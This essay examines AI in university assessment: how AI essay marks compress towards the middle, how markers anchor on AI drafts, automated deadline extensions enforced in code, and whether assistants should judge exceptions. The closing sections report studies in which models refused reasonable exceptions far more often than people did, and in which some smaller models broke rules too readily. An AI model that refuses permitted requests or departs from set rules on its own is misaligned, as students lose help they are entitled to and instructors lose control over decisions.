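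British universities group marks out of 100 into classes, with a first at 70 and above, an upper second in the 60s, a lower second in the 50s and a third in the 40s. The table shows how often the combined AI mark fell in the same class as the human mark, and how far apart the two marks were on average.

| University | Type of work | Same class | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Supervised exams | 63% | 5.2 marks |
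| Nottingham | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 marks |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 marks |

The Cambridge figure probably overstates how well the models mark. According to University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that results differed because the range of human marks differed, with the narrowest range at Cambridge. If most essays in a group deserve middling marks, software that gives every essay a middling mark will often be right.

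Human markers disagree with each other too, so a mismatch doesn't prove the AI was wrong about a particular essay. OpRaise reports that agreement at Cambridge, after correcting for chance, was close to what one would expect between two human markers. It was lower at the other two universities.

The pattern in the errors is more worrying than their average size. Every model pulled marks towards the middle. On average, the AI gave several marks fewer to an essay that a human marked at 75, and several more to one that a human marked at 50. AI and human marks agreed best in the high 50s and low 60s. Explicit warnings about this tendency didn't remove it, and neither did combining the models. The models also gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer or used a wider vocabulary, although length and vocabulary had almost no relationship with the human marks.

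Checking a mark with a second model doesn't help much, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. At least two of the three models chose the same class for over 99% of the essays, and their marks were closer to one another's than to the examiners'. An instructor who checks Claude's mark against Gemini's may be reassured that they agree when both have undervalued the same excellent essay.

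This pattern also matters for Melbourne's opt-out, which the university offers out of respect for students. If drafts pull final marks towards the middle, strong students would get better marks by opting out and weak students would get better marks by staying in.

A smaller study found the same compression in another subject. Researchers at Cardiff and Melbourne had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, under four sets of instructions. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports that overall marks were fairly similar on average, but marks for individual essays differed by as much as 40. A department that compared only the class average before and after adopting AI drafts might therefore conclude that nothing had changed.

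The student in the statistics course who got 62 for his essay thinks it deserves 68, a difference of six marks. Even at the two universities where the models did best, AI and human marks differed by more than five on average, so an AI mark of 68 would be weak evidence that he is right.

AI marking works better on questions that require less judgement. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, cites a study in which GPT-4 marked short answers about as well as expert humans. It also describes systems that match a new answer to one a human has already marked, which work well when marks depend on mentioning particular concepts. Universities have had ordinary software for marking questions with a single right answer for years. Canvas's Grading Assistance is poorly suited to those questions, and Instructure advises against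 using it for them.

An AI's marks can differ from a person's even on mathematical proofs, which might seem checkable because a step either follows or doesn't. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 30 students' answers to a hard five-part proof question. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate one and a system running on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer. The two humans chose the same rating for solution quality 87% of the time, while the software matched the graduate assistant 67% of the time. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time and the software agreed with either of them only a third of the time.

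The software often found real mistakes but took off more marks for them than the human markers did. It also penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor. Finding an error in a proof is a matter of logic, but deciding whether it is major or minor depends partly on what the course has taught and expects.

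o3-mini is an old model, and stronger ones have also appeared since OpRaise ran its tests. They should be better at finding mistakes and following complicated arguments. It is less clear that greater ability alone will tell a model how many marks a skipped step costs in this course, or what this department means by a first. For that it needs the course's own conventions and examples. OpRaise sensibly recommends that each university test the exact system it plans to use on its own assessments, and keep checking it afterwards, since a result for one model may not hold for the next.

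### Whether markers correct a wrong draft

An imperfect draft would do little harm if markers reliably corrected it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether they do, with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise from the subject they taught, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The page also showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out.

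The researchers had deliberately set the suggested mark of 5 three points away from the correct one. Some teachers saw work with four parts right, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw work with only one part right, which deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct mark.

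When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague were still off by 1.39 points on average, and those who thought it came from an AI were off by 1.59, a difference of 0.20. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the 1.39-point error.

When the suggested mark was too lenient, teachers were off by 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise, so the lenient results alone don't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But an analysis of both groups together found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

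The size of the error under both labels is more troubling than the 22%, which has attracted the most attention. These teachers had the answer in front of them, yet their marks were still off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Because every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't show how accurate they would have been without one. It does suggest that hiding the AI label would solve only a small part of the problem, since teachers also left a colleague's wrong mark largely uncorrected.

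To explain why teachers defer more to a harsh AI grader, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, as saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". Goulas and colleagues support this with a statistical analysis in which the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. This explanation is less well established than the deference itself, and the evidence for it is weaker than the 73% figure suggests. The teachers gave those ratings after they had entered their marks, and the same paper reports that they considered human graders more able than AI ones in both the harsh and the lenient case.

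The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but the result should still worry a department that plans to have its keenest AI users supervise the marking.

University markers may behave differently from the Greek teachers, who each marked one exercise in an online survey, with no real student affected and a 50-cent donation to charity as the incentive. A lecturer marking a final-year essay has more reason to be careful, but has no list of right and wrong answers to check the draft against. Goulas and colleagues point out that this kind of uncertainty could make people either rely more on the AI or think harder for themselves.

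Together, the two sets of results suggest that good students may get lower marks than they deserve. AI marks tend to be too low for the best essays, and when a mark was too low, the Greek teachers deferred to the AI more than to a colleague. Nobody seems to have tested whether both effects occur together in marking university essays, but a lecturer who would have given 75 might well see a draft mark of 68, find the comments reasonable, and settle on 70.

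Warnings may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified samples with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Of those who had information about its errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the rest. People who followed the AI's biased advice more readily also tended to rate it as more helpful, so markers' praise for the tool in a staff survey is poor evidence that they are checking its work.

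### What a full check costs

In the Ofqual paper, Williamson lists two problems with the obvious remedy of making markers review every draft properly. The marker may anchor on the AI's mark or approve it uncritically, and there is "no efficiency gain". Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications rather than degrees, but both problems apply equally to university essays.

In Copeland's example, 75,000 of the 85,000 words are the students' and 10,000 are the instructor's feedback. If the instructor still reads every essay, the draft can save her some of the writing but none of the reading. Writing is slower than reading, so the draft could save more time than you would expect from the word counts, but almost all of the saving would come from the comments rather than the mark. An instructor who saves most of her marking time has almost certainly stopped reading the essays.

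She can't get around this by reading the AI's comments instead. Williamson warns that the reasons given for a model's mark may not reflect how the model arrived at it. Only someone who has read the essay can tell whether a comment such as "the argument lacks a clear counterexample" is true, even though it sounds like the result of close reading.

Checking only a sample of the marks would be cheaper, but Williamson asks whether a human would have to re-mark everything if the sample turned up a bad mark that nobody could explain. A university that had cut its marking staff because of the software would find that difficult. Another option is selective grading, in which the software marks the answers it can score with high confidence and people mark the rest, though students in the same class may then be held to slightly different standards.

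Drafting may also weaken human oversight over time. People learn to recognise a first by marking hundreds of essays, and a new teaching assistant who has only ever edited drafts may not develop the judgement needed to reject one. OpRaise adds that a university may find it hard to return to human marking once it has moved staff and money elsewhere.

### Keeping the marker's judgement independent

Supporters of AI drafts have good replies to the anchoring problem. Each reply involves hiding the AI's mark until the marker has formed a view, and each gives up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

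One reply is to have a person and the software mark the same essay separately, and to send it to a reviewer if the two marks differ widely. Williamson notes that this avoids anchoring and lets the department monitor its markers. If one teaching assistant's marks keep differing from the AI's while the other seven assistants' don't, someone should look at a few of those essays.

A rule that flagged every gap of more than five marks between the AI's mark and the human's could overwhelm the reviewers, since the average gap in the OpRaise study was 5.2 or more. It would also flag many of the best and worst essays simply because the AI had pulled their marks towards the middle. A better rule would flag gaps that are unusual for essays at that level. If the AI normally gives 68 to essays that humans mark at 75, a 68 for one of them is no reason for concern, but a 52 is worth investigating.

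Earlier marks can anchor the reviewer too. Someone who sees "human 75, AI 52" may be tempted to split the difference instead of treating the gap as a warning, and so give a mark that neither reading of the essay supports. The reviewer should therefore mark the essay before seeing either number. The advisory board for the OpRaise project agreed that large differences should lead to further human review and that the AI's mark should never override the marker's.

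Parallel marking saves no time if one person already marks each essay, because that person still does all the work. It could save time on courses where two people mark everything, since the second person would need to read only the flagged essays. The LSE principles rule this out by barring AI from replacing a second marker "in any capacity". That seems a reasonable precaution while models tend to give middling marks, because two people can disagree about a brilliant but odd essay when a tired person and a model might not.

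A second reply is to show markers the AI's draft only after they have finished marking. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a semester-long trial of this in an upper-level machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. Written feedback was optional, and students had rarely received any. The teaching assistants marked each answer against a rubric and clicked "Done Grading". For a randomly chosen half of the answers, the software then displayed a draft comment, which the teaching assistant could use, edit or ignore. The instructors had asked for this order because they worried that teaching assistants would rely on the AI too much.

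The drafts increased the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 32%. Students found the comments about as useful as those written without a draft, and course experts who compared pairs of comments generally preferred the AI-assisted ones. But the assistants spent about ten seconds more per answer on the feedback stage when they had a draft, and no less time on each comment they wrote.

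This is good evidence that a course can use AI drafts while keeping them out of marking decisions. Mahinpei and colleagues didn't compare this order with showing the draft first, so the study doesn't establish whether it reduces anchoring. Students got more feedback from the same staff, which is worthwhile, but the findings don't support using AI drafts to cut marking hours. Both the amount of feedback and the use of the drafts fell over the semester, so the extra feedback may depend on keeping busy staff interested.

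A platform could enforce this order for marks too. In Canvas, Auto-Evaluate fills in the same rubric the instructor uses, so if she clicks it first, she never records a mark of her own. The software could instead keep the button inactive until she has rated every criterion. She might still lower her mark from 75 to 71 after seeing the AI's 68, so the system should keep both of her marks and prompt her for a reason when they differ. A good reason would be something in the essay, such as a misread table, rather than the AI's mark.

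The third reply is to drop the AI's mark and use the software to point out possible mistakes. It might report that a marker left a criterion blank, missed the last page of a script, or wrote glowing comments beside a low mark. The LSE guidance includes an example of the last kind, in which a teaching assistant uses AI to check whether the tone of comments on formative work matches the grades. These reports don't include a suggested mark, so the marker has much less to anchor on.

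The proof-marking study suggests that this division of work suits what the models do well. Disagreements between the human assistants often arose because one of them had missed an error. The software often identified errors correctly but deducted too many marks for them. A message such as "check the second step of part D" would use the software's ability to find errors and leave the number of marks to someone who knows the course. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly suggest that models are better suited to raising possible problems in proofs for human review than to choosing the final rating.

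Sydney's ban might rule out even this, if "at any stage" covers a mark that a person corrects after an AI flags an error. That would be a pity in the statistics course, where a student's four answers earned 30 marks but the recorded total is 28. Software can catch that error before the student sees it, and a teaching assistant can confirm it by adding four numbers.

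## The view that the assistant should settle routine deadline requests under fixed rules

Like adding up four marks, checking whether a student requested a two-day extension before the deadline takes no academic judgement. On this view, the instructor publishes a rule for short extensions, software grants every request that meets it, and staff handle the rest. Nobody approves the requests individually, but the instructor is still responsible for them, so a student who thinks two days is too short can raise it with the instructor.

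Staff approval rarely changes the outcome of short extension requests. According to the University of Bath's *Coursework extensions*, staff there grant most requests, especially those for a few days. If staff approve nearly every request, requiring their approval mostly makes students wait. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, analysed 12,060 conversations with a course assistant in three computer science courses and found that use stayed high from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. More than half of the conversations were about homework. A student working that late may only then realise that she won't finish on time, and would have to wait for staff to approve an extension.

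A published rule also treats students alike. Schwartz, Bohannan and colleagues (2023) report in *Developing a Tool to Automate Extensions to Support a Flexible Extension Policy* that students in large courses got inconsistent treatment when instructors and teaching assistants handled each request themselves. Under a rule, a student who writes one blunt line gets the same two-day extension as one who writes a moving email.

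These decisions are only partly reversible. An instructor can cancel a late penalty weeks later, but can't fairly take back an extension that a student has already relied on. Supporters can still say that a two-day extension granted by mistake usually does little harm, which is enough for their argument.

### Automatic extensions before language models

Universities were letting students and simple software grant short extensions before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Late Submission Policy*, from a 2012 course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gave each student four days of "self-granted extensions". By 2021, a computer science course at Berkeley was using a website called Beacon to manage similar "slip days". UC Berkeley's *What is Beacon?* explains that the site automatically approved a request if the student had enough days left, then deducted the days used. That year,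 Queensland University of Technology introduced an automatic 48-hour extension that required no documents, as Simonoski reported in *QUT Introduces New ‘Easier’ 48-Hour Extension Policy*.

*No time like extra time*, by Linden, Teakel and Tinkler, reports that almost half of Australian universities now offer some form of short extension without supporting documents. At Charles Sturt, their university, students can take an automatic seven-day extension on one assessment per unit each semester. In 2024, nearly 20,000 students took almost 60,000 of these extensions. At three minutes each, approving them by hand would have taken about 3,000 hours of staff time.

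These schemes usually leave emergencies to people. Under CS 61BL's *Deadline Philosophy*, from the summer 2025 version of the Berkeley course, students can use eight slip days through Beacon, but those with a family emergency or health crisis fill in a separate form for staff. Staff take one or two business days to reply, and the course warns students not to expect an answer within ten minutes at 11:50 p.m. It tells students who are still waiting at the deadline to submit what they have and keep working as if staff had agreed. The arrangement is workable, but students with emergencies wait longer than those with routine requests.

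### Flextensions

The best-documented tool of this kind is Berkeley's Flextensions, which teaching assistants for CS 161, a computer security course, developed in 2022. A student fills in a form with the assignment, the number of days and the reason. If the request is below the instructor's threshold, for example two days, the tool emails an approval and changes the date in Gradescope, the website where students submit their work. For longer requests, staff can ask the student to write to them or meet them first, in case something more serious is wrong. Some students told staff they were relieved that the professor wanted to check on them rather than tell them off.

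UC Berkeley's *Flextensions* describes about 90% of requests as "quick and one-time" but gives no breakdown. Schwartz and colleagues instead report that students tend to ask repeatedly and for several days at a time. Courses may differ, but a department shouldn't plan its staffing around the 90% figure. Schwartz and colleagues also report that requests surged once the tool made asking easier.

Berkeley has tried Flextensions only in computing and data courses, where software does most of the marking, so late submissions create little extra work. On an essay course, someone has to go back and mark the late essays after finishing the others.

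UC Berkeley's *Flextensions Updates* lists a new web version of the tool from August 2025 and, from February 2026, an option to move the late due date as well. Many courses accept late work only until this second deadline, so an extension that moves only the first leaves the student less time to submit late than her classmates have.

### From a message to a new date

A web form can do all this, but a language model's main advantage is that students can ask in their own words, in the place where they already ask about everything else. The model can also misread a message, a risk that a drop-down menu avoids. A sensible design therefore has the model interpret the request and ordinary code decide whether to grant it.

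In the invented statistics course, problem set 4 is due on Thursday at 5 p.m. On Wednesday at 10:40 p.m., a student writes, "could i have till saturday for pset 4? work has been mad this week". The model records the assignment (problem set 4), the deadline she wants (Saturday) and her reason (paid work). Her name and the time of the request come from her login and the server's clock, not from the model, so she can't ask on someone else's behalf or claim that she wrote yesterday. The assistant then shows her the record and asks her to confirm it.

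The code then checks four things:

- She is enrolled in the course.
- Problem set 4 is on the instructor's list of assignments open to extensions.
- The deadline hasn't passed.
- The new deadline is no more than 48 hours after the original one.

The last check has to count the extension from the original deadline, or she could get two days on Wednesday and two more on Friday. Nottingham Trent University's *Apply for an assessment deadline extension* prevents the same problem by giving students two automatic extensions a year but not letting them use both on one assessment.

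If the model took "Saturday" to mean 11:59 p.m. and the student confirmed it, the request would exceed the rule's 5 p.m. limit by seven hours. The code should grant the time until 5 p.m., and the assistant can offer to ask Dr Shah, the instructor, about the rest, though most students would probably decline.

The assistant should wait until Canvas confirms the new date before telling the student she has the extension. The student gets an email, and Dr Shah gets a line in a daily list. The log keeps the original message, the record the model made from it and the version of the rule that the code applied. If the wrong assignment's deadline changes, staff can use the log to see whether the model misread her message or the code was faulty. The new date also has to reach every other program that uses it. CS 61BL warns students that if they submit before staff approve an extension, the marking software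 may give them a score of 0.001 until someone reruns it.

The student's reason for requesting an extension doesn't affect the decision. It may still help staff support her, but it can also include things she would rather not share with eight teaching assistants, and Flextensions lets staff hide the column containing reasons.

### Why the rule belongs in code

A university could write the two-day rule into the model's instructions instead of code and let the model change the deadline. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a similar arrangement in a simulated airline service desk. The AI agents had the airline's written rules, but the booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even if it broke those rules. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, 78% of the failures were silent: the booking ended up wrong and no tool returned an error.

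The researchers then added four coded checks that ran before any change to a booking. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. For GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although they ran that test only once. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a small open model on airline tasks from the same benchmark, using software that converts a written policy into coded checks. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

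The best current models are stronger than any of these and probably break written rules less often, but the case for using code holds even if they follow rules well. Whether Saturday at 5 p.m. is within 48 hours of Thursday at 5 p.m. has one right answer, and a few lines of code produce it every time. The instructor can read those lines and test them on last year's requests before term starts. When code decides, a student also gains nothing by persuading the model, just as with an assistant that can't change dates.

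Coded rules can also fail. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote was right in only 5% of the cases it blocked. Yu and colleagues describe a rule, drawn automatically from a written policy, that required the agent to identify the customer before taking any action. The rule also blocked the two look-up tools the agent needed to do this, so no conversation could proceed. In the statistics course, a server clock running an hour fast would cause the system to reject every request made between 4 and 5 p.m. on the day of the deadline. A coding mistake affects every student in the same position, so it does more damage than a model's scattered mistakes but is easier to find and fix.

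Reddy and colleagues also ran a retail simulation in which the tools already enforced their own rules, and the extra checks added little. The simplest arrangement for a course is therefore to build the limit into the extension tool, so that it can't set a deadline more than 48 hours after the original, whatever date the model enters.

### A fourth request from the same student

Suppose the student also took two-day extensions on problem sets 2 and 3, and the following week she asks for two more days on problem set 5. Her request passes every check, and the published rule doesn't limit how often she can ask, so the code has to grant it. If it refused, the course would be enforcing a limit it hadn't told students about.

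But the extensions are no longer helping her much. If the problem sets are weekly and she works on one at a time, only the first two-day extension gave her extra time. She finishes each set two days late, so she starts the next one two days late and has seven days for it, like everybody else. She has been two days behind for a month, and somebody should ask her how things are going.

An automatic system can easily hide that a student is struggling. Academic staff at Charles Sturt were less enthusiastic about the seven-day extension than students were. One told Linden and colleagues that some struggling students had used it, and that staff couldn't offer the right support without knowing the reason. Before automation, students had to send the instructor an awkward email, which was a nuisance but made the instructor aware of the problem.

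One solution is to cap the number of extensions a student can get without giving a reason. Sale reports in *Mixed response to Monash extension policy* that Monash University students need no reason for their first short extension in a unit but must give a reason and evidence for any more. A cap protects the marking schedule, but it requires paperwork from a student just as she is falling behind. For the statistics course, it seems better to grant the fourth request and also alert a teaching assistant, who can write to the student and offer to talk. The published rule should mention the alert so that the message doesn't feel like surveillance, and the student should keep her two days whether or not she replies.

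### Deadlines the software should leave alone

Some deadlines can't move for one student without affecting others. Under the spring 2026 *Policies* for EECS 70, a Berkeley course, homework is due on Saturday afternoon and the solutions are released on Monday. A student with a two-day extension could still be working when the solutions came out. The course therefore gives extensions only for accommodations the campus has approved, and it drops everyone's three lowest homework scores so that a student who has a bad week gets help without having to ask.

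Marking capacity can also limit extensions. CS10, another Berkeley course, approves them as soon as a student fills in the form, but its *Syllabus* warns that late final projects may go unmarked because staff have limited time.

Extending a group deadline needs more than one person's consent. The University of Technology Sydney's *Short extensions* describes an automatic 72-hour extension in Canvas. For a group assignment, all the members should agree, and the one who applies must also email the subject coordinator and copy in the others. Software could collect a click from each member, but it couldn't detect whether someone agreed because the rest of the group was waiting.

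The model shouldn't have to work out which assignments are suitable for an extension. At Macquarie University, each unit guide labels every assessment "Yes" or "No" for a three-day extension, according to the university's *Short extensions*. The instructor can make that choice once per assignment, before term, and the code only has to look it up.

Universities also set limits that apply across courses. Nottingham Trent excludes resits from its automatic extensions, and its examiners decide how a delayed assessment affects a student's progress through the degree. Monash cut its short extension from five days to two and moved the authority to grant it from each unit's chief examiner to a central process. If a course assistant there had kept the old setting, it would have granted three extra days that the instructor no longer had the authority to give. It would be safer for the assistant to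 take the maximum from the university's current rules and let instructors change the settings only within that limit.

### Disability accommodations

When a disability office approves flexible deadlines, it may leave each new date to the student and the instructor. The University of Victoria's *Assignment extensions* describes the accommodation as confirmation that a student sometimes needs to negotiate due dates. Many of these extensions last one to four days.

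A two-day rule would therefore cover only some of these requests. CS 61BL automatically approves up to two days for students with this accommodation on all assignments, including some where other students can't use slip days. For a longer request, the software should show staff that the student's entitlement is already settled and that they only need to decide the date. It also shouldn't count these extensions towards the alert for repeated requests, or the student will get a message of concern every month for using an arrangement the university agreed to.

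Sometimes more time won't work even for her, for example if the solutions come out the next morning. The University of Victoria then expects the instructor to consider another form of the accommodation, such as a different assessment. San Bernardino Valley College's *Deadline Flexibility and Assignment Extensions Policy/Procedure* suggests giving the student early access to the assignment. Choosing among these options requires a conversation with someone who knows what the assignment is for.

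Automatic extensions also help disabled students. At Charles Sturt, students who already had formal access plans often used the no-questions extension instead, because they didn't have to mention the plan or negotiate with a lecturer. About 15% of the part-time students in the Australian survey had a disability or health condition that affected their studies but hadn't registered it, in some cases because a diagnosis cost too much or took too long. An extension rule that applies to everyone helps these students too, because they don't need a disability letter to use it.

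### Granting automatically and denying only through a person

*Who Handles Extensions*, from the course that produced Flextensions (CS 161), argues that instructors who adopt blanket policies to reduce bias end up turning students down "via Policy". This undermines disability accommodations and makes unintended cruelty routine. A student who gets an automatic no may conclude that she doesn't belong on the course, or blame herself for missing a deadline that everyone else seems to meet.

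The same page strongly recommends automating approvals but warns against automating or outsourcing rejections. This suggests the best reply for supporters of fixed rules, that software may grant a request but never finally deny one. A request that fails the checks goes to a person, who can still approve it.

Flextensions came close to this by accident. Its developers built it for a generous course and gave it no way to reject requests. Schwartz and colleagues list this as a shortcoming because staff on stricter courses have to write their refusals by hand. There is a good case for still leaving refusals to staff, because an instructor who has to write one will at least have to look at the request.

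Governments have also restricted automated refusals where much more is at stake. The Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that its immigration tools approve eligibility in the most routine cases, send the others to officers, and neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. Under a Washington State law that the National Law Review dates to June 2026, only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny a request for prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of treatment. California bars health insurers from using AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). California's restriction on delay is worth copying, because leaving a request unread until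 the deadline has passed has the same effect as refusing it.

The Canadian system also shows how the principle can weaken in practice. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study, supported by immigration lawyers' experience, which found that automated sorting affects outcomes well before an officer signs a refusal. If software approves all the easy cases, the ones that reach an officer already look doubtful. An instructor could easily come to assume that any request the assistant passes on didn't qualify for an extension. The assistant should instead state which condition for automatic approval the request missed ("asks for ten days; the automatic limit is two"), without suggesting a decision.

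Software can also deny a request by giving the student no way to make it. Macquarie's form shows only eligible assessments, so a student who needs more time on any other can't select it. UTS handles this better by telling students to contact the subject coordinator when the automatic extension isn't available. A course assistant could go further and forward the request unless the student withdraws it, since few students in the Michigan programming course took that extra step themselves.

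All this takes some staff time, including time spent on requests that were never going to succeed. If an instructor will accept nothing after a final date, the assistant should say so plainly and tell the student whom to ask about options outside the course. But it should always immediately grant whatever part of a request the rule allows. The bereaved student who asked for ten days would then have two of them that night, and Dr Shah could decide about the other eight before the two ran out.

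## The view that the assistant should weigh exceptions itself

Some people would let the assistant decide about the other eight days too. It would read the student's message, consider what the rule about documents is for, and grant or refuse the exception. The instructor could overrule it but wouldn't see the request first.

The first reason to let the assistant weigh exceptions itself is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. The statistics course asks for documents when students request longer extensions because some would otherwise invent a reason, but turning away a student whose family doesn't have a death certificate yet does nothing to prevent that. The university that penalised a student for being four minutes late on the anniversary of a relative's death may well have followed its own rule exactly.

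Course staff usually decide on exceptions case by case, which is slow and, with eight teaching assistants, inconsistent. A single AI assistant could answer all 400 students at any hour, and supporters expect it to apply the same standard to everyone.

Supporters also have some reason to think that a model can identify a rule's purpose. If a rule against shoes exists to keep a floor clean, someone in brand-new shoes breaks its wording but doesn't defeat its purpose. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people consider both wording and purpose when they judge whether someone broke a rule, and earlier studies found that models' judgements correlated very highly with people's. But a model may recognise that applying a rule would not serve its purpose and still be unwilling to set the rule aside.

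### How models handled exceptions

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested that willingness. They wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it, and made six versions of each, varying the size of the breach or the strength of the reason. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. Each of 303 people in the United States saw one version of every scenario, so about fifty people judged each version. They answered yes or no and gave a reason. By the April 2026 revision, the researchers had put the same questions to thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

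When the flour cost $10.01, 92% of people bought it, while the models in the first round of tests almost always refused. Under a policy of accepting only shirts in their original condition, 72.7% of people would take back a shirt that had arrived torn, but most models wouldn't. People were less willing to make an exception when the breach was larger. About 60% would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside a ten-mile limit, but only 9% would go 15 miles beyond it. GPT-4o refused significantly more often than people did in 58 of the 60 versions. Google's Gemini models were somewhat more flexible than OpenAI's.

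The researchers then tried three ways of making the models more flexible. First they told the model to use an ethical theory, which had little effect. Under consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, GPT-4o still wouldn't buy the $10.01 flour, because the friend might be upset. Under virtue ethics, it refused because the purchase would be a minor breach of integrity.

Step-by-step reasoning slightly narrowed the gap between the share of people who refused each version and the share of the model's answers that refused it. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering by default, were also much stricter than people.

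Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained some models on people's yes-or-no answers and others on those answers plus the reasons people gave. This table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
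| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The last row is the most encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to handle unforeseen situations. A model trained only on the flour scenario, for example, also came closer to people's decisions about flights and pizza. The match got worse when the researchers shuffled the versions within each scenario, so the models hadn't simply learned to say yes more often.

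DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues emphasise that models need to learn from people's reasons as well as their decisions. This held for GPT-4o, which did better with fifty explained answers than with 303 unexplained ones, but Gemini did slightly better without the reasons. An instructor who has kept years of decisions but few explanations might therefore still have useful training data, although the model would also learn any unfairness in those decisions.

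### Whether newer models are as strict

The strongest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. Other work suggests that strictness depends heavily on the scenario and the instructions. In Khan's *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), GPT-4o reached the answer Khan considered right in sixteen of twenty new scenarios without any help. It reached nineteen when a prompt made it decide whether the rule was a firm constraint or a flexible guideline, and then weigh the results of breaking it. Three more right answers are weak evidence, but a course could try such a prompt in an afternoon.

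*GAIN*, by Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), comes closest to testing this on newer models. It used 1,200 invented business scenarios in which people and models could follow a rule, depart from it or escalate to a superior. In the basic scenarios, people followed the rule 72% of the time, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did so about as often. Three smaller models, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, departed from it in at least 68% of cases. Some models are therefore too lax, and a department that knew only the flour example might not think to check for this.

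The option to escalate made a large difference. When the scenario added pressure to break the rule, such as an emotional appeal or a client's threat of bad publicity, GPT-5 escalated between 54% and 72% of cases, up from 31%. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues had allowed only yes or no answers. The models might have escalated some of the cases they refused if they had had that choice, and a new teaching assistant would often be right to escalate too.

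### What agreement with people is worth

A model that matched the survey perfectly wouldn't necessarily make good decisions about a course. In one of the ten scenarios, a professor has repeatedly told the class that the final paper is due at noon, with no extensions or exceptions, and a student who took "12pm" to mean midnight hands it in late. The researchers ordered the versions of this scenario by how often people refused the paper, and their order implies that people refused it more often at 12:30 p.m. than at 6:30 p.m. It's hard to think of a principle that would justify this difference, and with about fifty people per version it may be chance, but a model trained to match people's answers would learn it anyway.

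Matching human refusal rates can also make decisions arbitrary. If 40% of people would refuse a request, a model matches them exactly by refusing that request 40% of the time. The split among 303 people reflects differences of opinion, but a model that reproduces it in a single course can give two students with identical circumstances different answers for no reason.

The people in the survey weren't professors either, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow rules more closely, though professionals sometimes follow them less closely. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Law students decided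 more like GPT-4o. The groups of judges were very small. The defendant's remorse was also arguably irrelevant to the law, so the judges' flexibility may have been a fault. Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better.

A death in the family is relevant to an extension request, but how movingly the student describes it isn't. An experienced instructor may also have trouble separating the two.

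There is also evidence that models can make decisions similar to the public's but different from those of the people who do the job. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) had models choose which homeless households should get scarce housing support. In simple comparisons, the models chose much as lay people did. But when they ranked real households, their rankings changed from one run to the next. The rankings also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the existing scoring systems, which weren't very good at it either.

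### Ten days for a bereaved student

Another scenario from the exceptions study resembles the bereavement request. An airline customer whose ticket doesn't allow changes wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father. People were most willing to change the flight when the father was entering a hospice and least willing when he was going on holiday.

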